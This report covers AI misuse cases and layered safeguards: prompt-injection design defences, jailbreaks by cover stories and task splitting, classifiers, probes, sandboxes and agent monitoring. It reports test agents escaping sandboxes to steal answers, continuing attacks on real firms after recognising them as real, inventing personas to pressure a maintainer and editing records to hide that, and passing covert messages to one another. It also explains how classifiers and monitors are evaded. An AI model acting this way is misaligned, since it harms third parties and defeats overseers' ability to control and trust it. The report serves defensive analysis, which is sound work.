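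If the rule allowed the assistant to reply to anyone who had written first, the attacker would gain approval by sending the email. If the assistant could edit the list of contacts, injected instructions could make it add the attacker's address. The company would also have to block other ways to send data out, such as calendar invitations and automatically loaded images. The rule would still fail if the attacker had taken over an approved supplier's mailbox, so the company might require approval for any message with a confidential attachment.

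Employees would have to approve each new customer before the assistant could write to them, which would be a small burden for most departments but a large one for sales. Training remains useful because a model that resists injection causes fewer false alarms and is less likely to delete a file or mislead its user. Training also reduces harm within the company, where the rule doesn't restrict messages.

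### Separating the plan from the data

A list of recipients works for email, but an agent that uses many tools needs a more general protection. David C points to a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, separates the choice of which actions to take from the data used in those actions.

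Suppose an employee asks her assistant to send a signed contract to the address in Priya's latest email. One model receives this request but none of the emails, and writes a short program to find Priya's latest email, extract the address, find the contract and send it. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the email to a second model that cannot use tools. Instructions hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without access to the emails.

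The hidden instructions might still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Priya's. CaMeL therefore keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before each action, the software checks this record against rules written in advance. A rule might allow the assistant to send a lunch menu to an address found in an email, but require the employee's approval to send a contract. The design resembles a parameterised query, since the program is fixed and the email can only supply values.

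The design makes some requests harder to carry out. If the employee says, "Do whatever Priya asks in her email," the first model cannot write a complete program without knowing what the email says. The system must either ask the employee for more detail or let the email influence the plan, which weakens the protection. Companies also have to write and maintain rules for each tool, and rules that are too strict produce constant requests for approval.

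CaMeL does not guarantee that the data is true. If an email contains a false delivery date, or hidden text that distorts a summary, the assistant may still pass on the error without taking any forbidden action. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for tasks where even the remaining risk is unacceptable.

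## What do real breaches and misuse cases show?

Researchers reported the EchoLeak flaw before any known theft of data, but other failures have caused damage. Criminals and spies have used hosted models to break into organisations, and in 2026 several AI agents entered third parties' systems during security tests. A case is evidence about refusal training only if the model's trained refusals were active, but developers often turn off some protections for testing.

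### Attackers who posed as security testers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, code-named GTG-2002, who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal organisations' data, then threatened to publish it unless they paid. The agent looked for weak points in networks, collected passwords and copied files. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude also analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

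The criminal gave Claude Code a cover story. A file of standing instructions, used in every session, described the work as authorised security testing for companies with support contracts. This was plausible, because companies do pay professionals to break into their networks. But Claude also wrote ransom notes, which an authorised tester has no reason to send. The model's refusal training therefore failed even when the request was a clear sign of a crime.

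Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, GTG-1002, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

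These attackers also claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate copies of Claude that did not have access to the wider plan. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of this method a year earlier. Better refusal training might have led Claude to refuse to write the ransom notes in the GTG-2002 case, but the requests in this case contained much less evidence of harm.

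Claude's errors did hinder the group, which had to check its results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. These errors came from the model's limited ability rather than a safeguard, so more reliable models will probably hinder attackers less.

### How Anthropic found the accounts

Anthropic detected the group GTG-1002 because its attack went on for so long. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and warning victims. By then the group had broken into some of its targets.

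GTG-2002 seems to have got past all of Anthropic's routine checks. Anthropic indicates that it found the operation through ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators look for suspicious activity without waiting for an alert. It then began developing a classifier for this kind of attack. Investigators also had to go looking for a Chinese group that used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnam. The group appears to have compromised telecommunications companies and government databases there.

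A ban also cannot take back what the model has already produced. In another case, Claude helped a Russian-speaking developer write malicious programs, which appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files.

Account checks work best when they recognise someone before the first prompt. In October 2024, a North Korean group created four Claude accounts. Automatic checks immediately banned two of them, probably because the group had used internet addresses that outside researchers had already linked to North Korea. The group abandoned the other two without using them. Claude's refusal training played no part, but the group continued its wider campaign without Claude and, according to outside researchers, has compromised more than 140 victims.

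According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of misuse from partner organisations and public sources as well as from its own staff and detection tools. Monitoring therefore depends partly on what outsiders notice.

### Newer cases, and what Claude refused

The same methods were still working in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which involved large thefts of private data. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another attack, they went from one stolen access code to full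 control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, which leaves little time for a human reviewer to notice.

A French-speaking political activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name. Anthropic believes one person made all of it.

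The activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use its Claude account. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys weaken account monitoring because the attacker's requests are mixed with those of a legitimate business, and banning the account cuts off the victim. They could also weaken OpenAI's practice of having its Astra model refuse more requests from accounts that look risky, since a stolen account may have a good history.

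Some misuse is hard to tell from honest work, even with full knowledge of the account. A group in China, which included two computer science students, directed Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and test them on the group's own copies. Security companies do this too, and one of the students had interned at one. Unlike those companies, the group also tried to break into about 50 organisations.

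Claude refused some requests from a user in the Central African Republic who produced pro-Russian propaganda for a radio station. The user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to scoring the station's journalists on their politics, the user kept the scores but gave them neutral labels. The refusals made the operation somewhat less dangerous, but Anthropic discovered and ended it only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

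Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models in this period, which involved copying a model's abilities. It says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. That may explain why it found so little misuse, but Anthropic also restricted who could use Mythos, and it may have missed some cases. At least one criminal tried to get access to such a model, attacking about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and none of them worked.

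### Can outsiders check these accounts?

Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do but sees much less of what happens on a victim's network. Its report on GTG-1002 names no victims and gives no technical details, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could compare with their own records. The instructions and ransom notes shown in the GTG-2002 report are simulations. The National (2026) quoted an unnamed X user who complained that the media uncritically repeat claims from Anthropic that nobody can verify. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but the complaint is fair of the 2025 reports.

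Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. It cites the GTG-1002 case to argue that security teams should use AI for defence, and it sells an AI model that can do this.

The September 2026 report is easier to check because it includes technical details for several operations. Microsoft had also published its own account of one of the Russian group's methods, attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved in the radio operation.

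Anthropic reports that Claude helped these attackers even though the company had trained it not to. This is the claim most relevant to refusal training, and it is probably reliable, since the company gains little by inventing failures of its own product. The claim that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is less certain, because it is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the speed and volume of requests.

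### Agents that broke out of security tests

In 2026, AI agents also broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises and similar tests. In these tests, a participant attacks a practice system, often to find hidden text.

OpenAI's agents went furthest. According to IBM's summary of the company's account, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in a software package system to reach the internet, moved through OpenAI's research network, and broke into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' normal safeguards for the test, which SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* identifies as ExploitGym. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

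METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought their main aim was to understand how the scoring software worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. The break-in is well established, but the agents' purpose is less clear.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The security firm Irregular had provided the test environments, which were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access.

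The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses on public models. The three incidents went differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company was real, and in all four it continued.
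- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen passwords to get further into that company's systems. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
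- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it worked out that the application had no connection with the exercise and must be real, and it stopped without being told to.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and in most of them the model probably never encountered a suitable target. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance.

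Other developers' models also attacked outside systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise in which one of its models broke into a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, again because the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. IBM reports that a Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service after a similar error in an Irregular test. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that they did not establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures are weaker evidence of a pattern than their number suggests because, according to OpenAI, incidents at several labs came from the same testing environment.

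### AISI's 122 runs

AISI, by contrast, had connected its agents to the internet deliberately. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it wanted to measure what the models could do with the resources of a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts to attack two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

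In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, one of the volunteers who decide which changes to accept. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

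Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, Sol reused an access code that another developer's agent had left in public.

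On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring. The maintainer had rejected the malicious code by judgement alone. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

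The task instructions were also partly to blame. OpenAI says they named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not thought models with alignment training needed such guidance. In some runs, an error also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise by the intended route. But some agents crossed the boundary even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

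When they published their accounts, Anthropic and AISI were arranging for METR to review the incidents independently. AISI was still unsure whether its agents had treated the people they contacted as real or as part of the exercise.

### Evidence about containment and evidence about training

None of these tests measured how well a complete commercial product resists misuse. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did, but those safeguards were off, so the incidents don't show whether this is true. The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence about refusal training for the same reason.

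The cases are much stronger evidence about containment. OpenAI's sandbox had a flaw that its models could find, and OpenAI has since changed its containment. Anthropic and Irregular each wrongly assumed that a test environment was closed, and would have found the mistake by checking the connection. AISI opened the connection itself and did not watch closely enough. Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the people running the test.

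The incidents at Anthropic also provide some evidence about training, because the models kept their safety training. The task began as a legitimate exercise, so the models had no reason to refuse it at the start, but their training could have made them stop once the target turned out to be real. Opus 4.7 did not stop in any of its four cases, and Mythos 5 correctly suspected that the target was real but then convinced itself otherwise.

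In both cases, the model acted on false information that made an attack seem acceptable. The spies in the GTG-1002 case lied to Claude about who they were, while Anthropic misinformed its models by accident. Training a model to doubt such information could reduce both problems, but it would also make the model less useful to genuine security testers.

The research model that stopped is the best sign in these incidents that training can help. It was the newest of the three, and Anthropic considers the pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that it did not run a controlled comparison. The three models faced different exercises, and the newest one stopped in a single run, after it had already broken in. Anthropic also does not identify what in the model's training led it to stop.

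AISI's results make it harder to assume that newer models will behave better without further work. Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models available in July 2026 and took almost all of the unsanctioned actions. A weaker model may have stayed within the limits only because it gave up sooner. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, suggests training models to judge a whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. This would address both the gradual drift in these tests and the divided tasks of GTG-1002, if one model has access to the whole sequence.

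### Cases that never become public

Reported misuse cases can make refusal training look less effective than it is, because there is no incident to report when a model refuses to help with a crime and the person gives up. Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse a model, refusals stop 9,900 of them, and ten of the remaining 100 do serious damage. If only those ten cases become public, refusal training will appear to have failed every time, even though it stopped 99 per cent of the attempts.

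Published misuse cases are not a representative sample. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to classify what the users were doing, so people who gave up after one or two refusals would rarely qualify. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though the paper accepts that better detection may explain part of this increase. Anthropic also says that the cases in its September 2026 report are not typical misuse, since it selected the most notable and novel ones.

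Other serious cases are missing because nobody has noticed them. The two organisations that Anthropic reached about its agents' break-ins had not detected them, and would probably never have known if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted the review. Attackers who use open-weight models do not appear in any developer's account records. IBM found in its 2026 survey of data breaches that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, which suggests that developers' reports cover only a small part of the problem, although some of those breaches may not have involved a hosted model or a failed refusal.

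The table includes the agent incidents and the misuse cases with the clearest information about what failed.

| Case | Protection active | Protection that failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean accounts, 2024 | Automatic account checks | None before the group gave up | Checks when the accounts were created |
| GTG-2002, data extortion, 2025 | Refusal training, account monitoring | Refusal training and routine monitoring | Anthropic's investigators went looking |
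| GTG-1002, espionage, 2025 | Refusal training, account monitoring | Refusal training; monitoring reacted after some break-ins | Long-running activity triggered detection |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Refusal training, account monitoring | Refusal training; stolen keys hid the user from monitoring | Anthropic's investigation |
| Radio propaganda, Central African Republic, 2026 | Refusal training, account monitoring | Refusals that the user worked around | Tip from outside investigators |
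| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Sandbox, with other safeguards reduced | Sandbox | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its agents |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April 2026 | Safety training; classifiers and monitoring off | Isolation from the internet; two of three models did not stop | Review of old test records |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test, July 2026 | Supposed isolation from the internet, with other safeguards reduced | Isolation from the internet | Irregular told OpenAI |
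| AISI's 122 runs, July 2026 | Model training, sandbox, general security monitoring; classifiers off | Model training in 10 runs; no limits on internet use | Alert about unusual data transfers |

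## What do protections outside the model add?

Anthropic and AISI had turned off some of their usual protections when their agents attacked real systems in 2026. Those protections use information that the model's training cannot supply. For example, a provider can compare all of an account's requests over several months, and a firewall can block a connection regardless of how the model has classified the target. But added layers cost money, take time, and sometimes get in the way of honest users.

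### Classifiers that read the conversation

Many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between a model's need to be helpful and its need to be cautious. A classifier outside the model only has to label text, so an instruction to answer in a particular style affects it less.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. Anthropic trains the classifiers on harmless and harmful examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and prohibited content, called a constitution. Some of the examples are in other languages or imitate known jailbreaks. To prohibit something new, the company can edit the list and generate more examples without waiting for real cases.

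Sharma and colleagues tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without classifiers. Without them, 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded; with them, 4.4 per cent did. The classifiers also added about 23 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. Because the prompts were based on known attacks, the low success rate is weak evidence that the classifiers would stop new kinds.

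*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found later. The input classifier could miss a harmful request if someone split it into pieces and spread them through harmless text. The output classifier read answers without the questions, so it could miss an answer that used harmless names for dangerous chemicals.

Such disguises also make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of difficult science questions correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3 per cent with one disguise and 49 per cent with another. An attacker who needs a disguise may therefore get a wrong answer, though some disguises seem to do much less damage than others.

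Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took about 50 per cent more compute, so they then built a two-stage version. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger, more accurate one. Only the larger classifier can block an exchange, so the small one can be set to flag exchanges on slight evidence without causing many refusals.

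Anthropic paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per million queries | Cost relative to the exchange classifier |
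|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.19 |

At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 queries, so finding only two could be luck. The time they needed also suggests an improvement. Against the older system, they found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

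### Classifiers that read the model's internal state

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation classifier, or probe, reuses these numbers, so it needs very little extra computation. The simplest kind gives each token a score:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are values the probe learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over several consecutive tokens when training their probes, so that a single odd word would not flag a whole answer.

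The final system screens all traffic with a probe, then checks anything suspicious with a probe and a separate classifier combined. The combination works better than either alone because the two detect different signs of harm. The system needs one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. If the original classifiers added 23 per cent to the computation needed to run a model, this system would add a little under 1 per cent.

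Anthropic's classifier system flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, when the company ran it in the background without blocking anyone. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. These are strong results, but the classifiers cover weapons that few customers have reason to ask about. A classifier for computer security has to classify far more borderline requests.

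In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google trained probes to recognise prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Checking every prompt with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. A probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as such a model, and their best probes were about as accurate.

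However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that a simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a document of 10,000 tokens contains 100 about an attack. If those tokens score 5 each, the rest score −1, and the probe flags anything with an average above zero, the document passes:

(100 × 5 − 9,900 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.94

A probe that rates a document by its highest-scoring run of ten tokens would score the same document 5 and flag it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected works roughly like this, taking a weighted average within each run.

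The researchers also combined a probe with a language model. The probe approved prompts with low scores, flagged those with high scores, and passed the rest to the language model. Fewer than a tenth of the prompts needed this second check, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Google now uses probes in its public Gemini products. But the researchers found that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapted to them, so the main benefit is that providers can afford to check all their traffic.

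OpenAI uses activation classifiers with two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. If a classifier detects a possible biological or cyber danger while the model is writing, the output pauses and a second model checks it. The system then releases the rest of the answer or blocks it. Honest users may wait a little, but the check happens before the dangerous part reaches anyone.

OpenAI reports that its monitors catch 94.8 per cent of harmful cases in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity, so they miss about one in 19 and one in five respectively. The rate is probably lower in cybersecurity because attackers' requests look so much like defenders'. If a monitor missed each harmful exchange independently 19.4 per cent of the time, three in a row would escape less than 1 per cent of the time. However, someone who finds a disguise that works will probably reuse it, so the misses are unlikely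 to be independent.

OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they also hinder some legitimate work. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, users can send a blocked request to a less capable model. This option gives legitimate programmers some help without giving attackers access to the more capable one.

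### Patterns across an account

Reading single conversations more carefully would not solve the problem of the spies who divided each attack into harmless-looking tasks. For this reason, OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. They can combine evidence that would be too weak to act on by itself:

odds of an attacker = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

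Each r is how many times more likely an attacker is than an honest user to send a particular request. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a user asks how to map a company's network, then which of its programs are out of date, then how to copy a large database quickly. If an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send each request, one request raises the probability that the user is an attacker to only about one in 5,000. Ten such requests raise it to 9 per cent, and 20 raise it to 99 per cent.

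In practice, the evidence builds up more slowly because the requests are related. A professional security tester who sends one will probably send the others too. At 9 per cent, a ban would be wrong ten times out of 11, but having a person look at the account would be reasonable.

Providers can also compare accounts. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for cyber and biological misuse, attempts to copy its models' abilities, and misbehaviour by the models themselves. These investigations can combine information from several accounts, so an attacker gains less by splitting a project among them. The attacker could still split the requests among OpenAI, Anthropic and an open-weight model, and neither company would see all of them.

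Account monitoring gives users less privacy, because the provider must keep conversations and search them for signs of crime. It also detects misuse more slowly than a classifier, because a pattern appears only after the model has answered several requests.

### Identity checks and trusted access

A security engineer and a criminal can send the same request, so a provider checks evidence from outside the conversation, such as a person's identity, employer and intended work, before granting trusted access. OpenAI has such programmes for computer security (Daybreak) and the life sciences (Rosalind).

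Trusted access reduces the number of legitimate users that strict safeguards turn away. In the earlier example, where one sender in 1,000 was a criminal, refusing a request turned away 999 legitimate users. If 900 of them had trusted access, the refusal would affect only 99. The provider could then block more borderline requests from the public without depriving most defenders of the model's help.

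People left out of a trusted access programme may still have good reasons for asking. An independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a small hospital may never have heard of the programme before criminals break in. Trusted access would have helped Hugging Face analyse the July attack only if the company already had it or could have got it within hours.

A vetted account is also more useful to steal than an ordinary one, and an identity check cannot predict whether an employee will later misuse their access. Providers therefore still need to monitor trusted users, but with different rules, because a classifier that blocks all working attack code would make the trusted-access programme useless to the people it was set up for.

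### Keeping an agent inside its limits

A provider can block a chatbot's dangerous answer before anyone reads it. But an agent can do harm without giving anyone an answer, so the provider also needs to control what the agent can access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three boundaries around the models OpenAI is training. A sandbox restricts the model's privileges. The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, which isolates it from the real computer. Network controls cut the entire group of computers off from the internet. A model that escapes the sandbox still has to get through the virtual machine and the network controls.

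OpenAI rebuilt its research systems this way after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents had found that they could write files to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to be isolated, and to reach the internet. Every agent needed packages, so the service gave all of them a way out of their sandboxes.

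Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. If a password works only for one task and expires afterwards, an agent that later finds it in an old file can't use it.

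The new system also had a flaw. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent places.

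OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Finding such weaknesses in a test is useful, but it also suggests that more remain.

OpenAI reports that containment has caused substantial engineering costs and delays. In August it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly to strengthen its research environments. Without internet access, a model also cannot practise on live websites, although its eventual users may want it to work on them.

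Investigators need a reliable record of what an agent did, especially since the agent in AISI's test edited the record of its earlier activity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that recommend write-once storage, which lets software add to a record but not change it. Write-once storage makes a break-in harder to conceal, but does not prevent one.

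### Watching what an agent does

An agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions. OpenAI argues that a monitor should assess the likely outcome of a sequence of actions, as well as whether each action is allowed. Reading a customer list, compressing a file and uploading it may each be routine, but together they could be theft.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-stage monitoring system, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how cases move through it. Probes flag anything that might be concerning, even if this causes false alarms. A language model then reviews the monitored agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the review finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive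 work, a final automated investigation compares the monitored agent's transcript with network records to decide whether to alert a person.

Because the probes may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity they did not flag. A single harmful action that the probes miss therefore has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the reviewer. If an agent takes 20 such actions and each is sampled independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. For the most advanced training runs and internal programming work, the reviewer checks the activity directly, without the probes.

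This takes more computation than classifying chat messages. In August, Help Net Security reported an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring added 20 per cent to the computation used for the work being monitored.

The monitors were not active in the security tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, its current monitors raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, notes that OpenAI has not published independent validation of this result. OpenAI had also expanded the monitoring system with that incident in mind. The DNS case is better evidence because the monitors caught it as it happened.

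An alert is useful only if someone can stop the agent in time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works on the computers that run the models, so researchers do not each have to add a stop button. If Control Room fails, output also stops. But faster shutdown software cannot shorten the time people take to decide, which the 35 seconds do not include. In the DNS case, two and a half hours passed between the start of human review and the end of the work.

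Monitoring also depends on what the model reveals, because cheating is easier to catch when the model writes down its plan. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding the model's reasoning from the software that scores its answers in training. If that software penalised dishonest plans, the model might learn to stop writing them down but still carry them out.

### How the balance changes before and after release

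OpenAI groups its protections into four layers. Alignment, which includes refusal training, shapes what the model tries to do. Sandboxing and other security measures limit what the model can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring finds problems so that people can respond.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because a model may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It does not rely on sandboxing alone either, because its agents escaped from a sandbox in July.

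Once OpenAI employees start using the model for everyday work, it gains access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. A sandbox that blocked all of these would make the model useless for that work. OpenAI therefore tests the model's behaviour before this stage and then relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. It normally expects employees who use Codex to run Auto-Review, which checks potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

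After public release, OpenAI has many more users, some of whom want the model to cause harm. It can add outside testing, account investigations and trusted access, but it has much less control over the computers and data that customers connect to the model. Training therefore matters most after release, when the most people are trying to get around it.

### A harmful request

Suppose a criminal asks GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program that exploits a flaw in a hospital's records system. If the criminal used the same payment card or internet address in an earlier attack, an account check may stop them before they send anything. Otherwise, Sol may refuse, as it was trained to. The criminal then claims to be a security tester hired by the hospital, and Sol begins to answer.

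An activation classifier may now pause the output while a second model checks the exchange. If the story also deceives the second model, the criminal gets the program. A later review might connect the request with others from the same account, such as one for the names of the hospital's night staff, and lead to a ban. The ban would stop further help, but the criminal would still have the program, and the hospital would have to rely on its own defences against it. A real tester with trusted access would not have needed a story to persuade Sol.

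### An agent's action

Suppose an agent in training cannot solve a programming task and could try to get the answer from another company's server. Its training may lead it to give up or report the problem. If it tries to connect anyway, the sandbox should block the connection. If it exploits a flaw in the sandbox, it is still inside a virtual machine on a network with no route to the internet, and any password it has picked up may have expired.

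If the agent gets past all of these, the reviewer may notice from its reasoning or tool use. An investigating agent can then compare the first agent's transcript with the network records and alert the staff on duty, who can use Control Room to stop the first agent. They may still be too late to prevent a break-in that takes only a few minutes.

If an employee gave the same agent the same task after training, the agent might have internet access for legitimate reasons. The network would then allow the connection, so OpenAI would have to rely on the model's training, Auto-Review and monitoring to stop it. The other company could still protect itself by requiring a password that the agent did not have.

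## How much do the layers protect when combined?

A criminal who asks GPT-5.6 Sol for a program to attack a hospital may have to get past an account check, the model's refusal training and two classifiers. If each of these four layers missed one attempt in ten, and they failed independently, only one attempt in 10,000 would get through. But a request that gets past one layer may well be more likely to get past the others, in which case more attempts would succeed.

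### When two layers miss the same requests

Suppose that two layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If they fail independently, both miss the same request 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each layer and r is the correlation between their misses. At r = 0 the failures are independent, and at r = 1 the two layers always miss the same requests. At r = 0.5 the result is

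0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

The second layer therefore reduces the miss rate from 10 to 5.5 per cent. This is a useful improvement, but a developer who assumed the layers fail independently would have expected 1 per cent.

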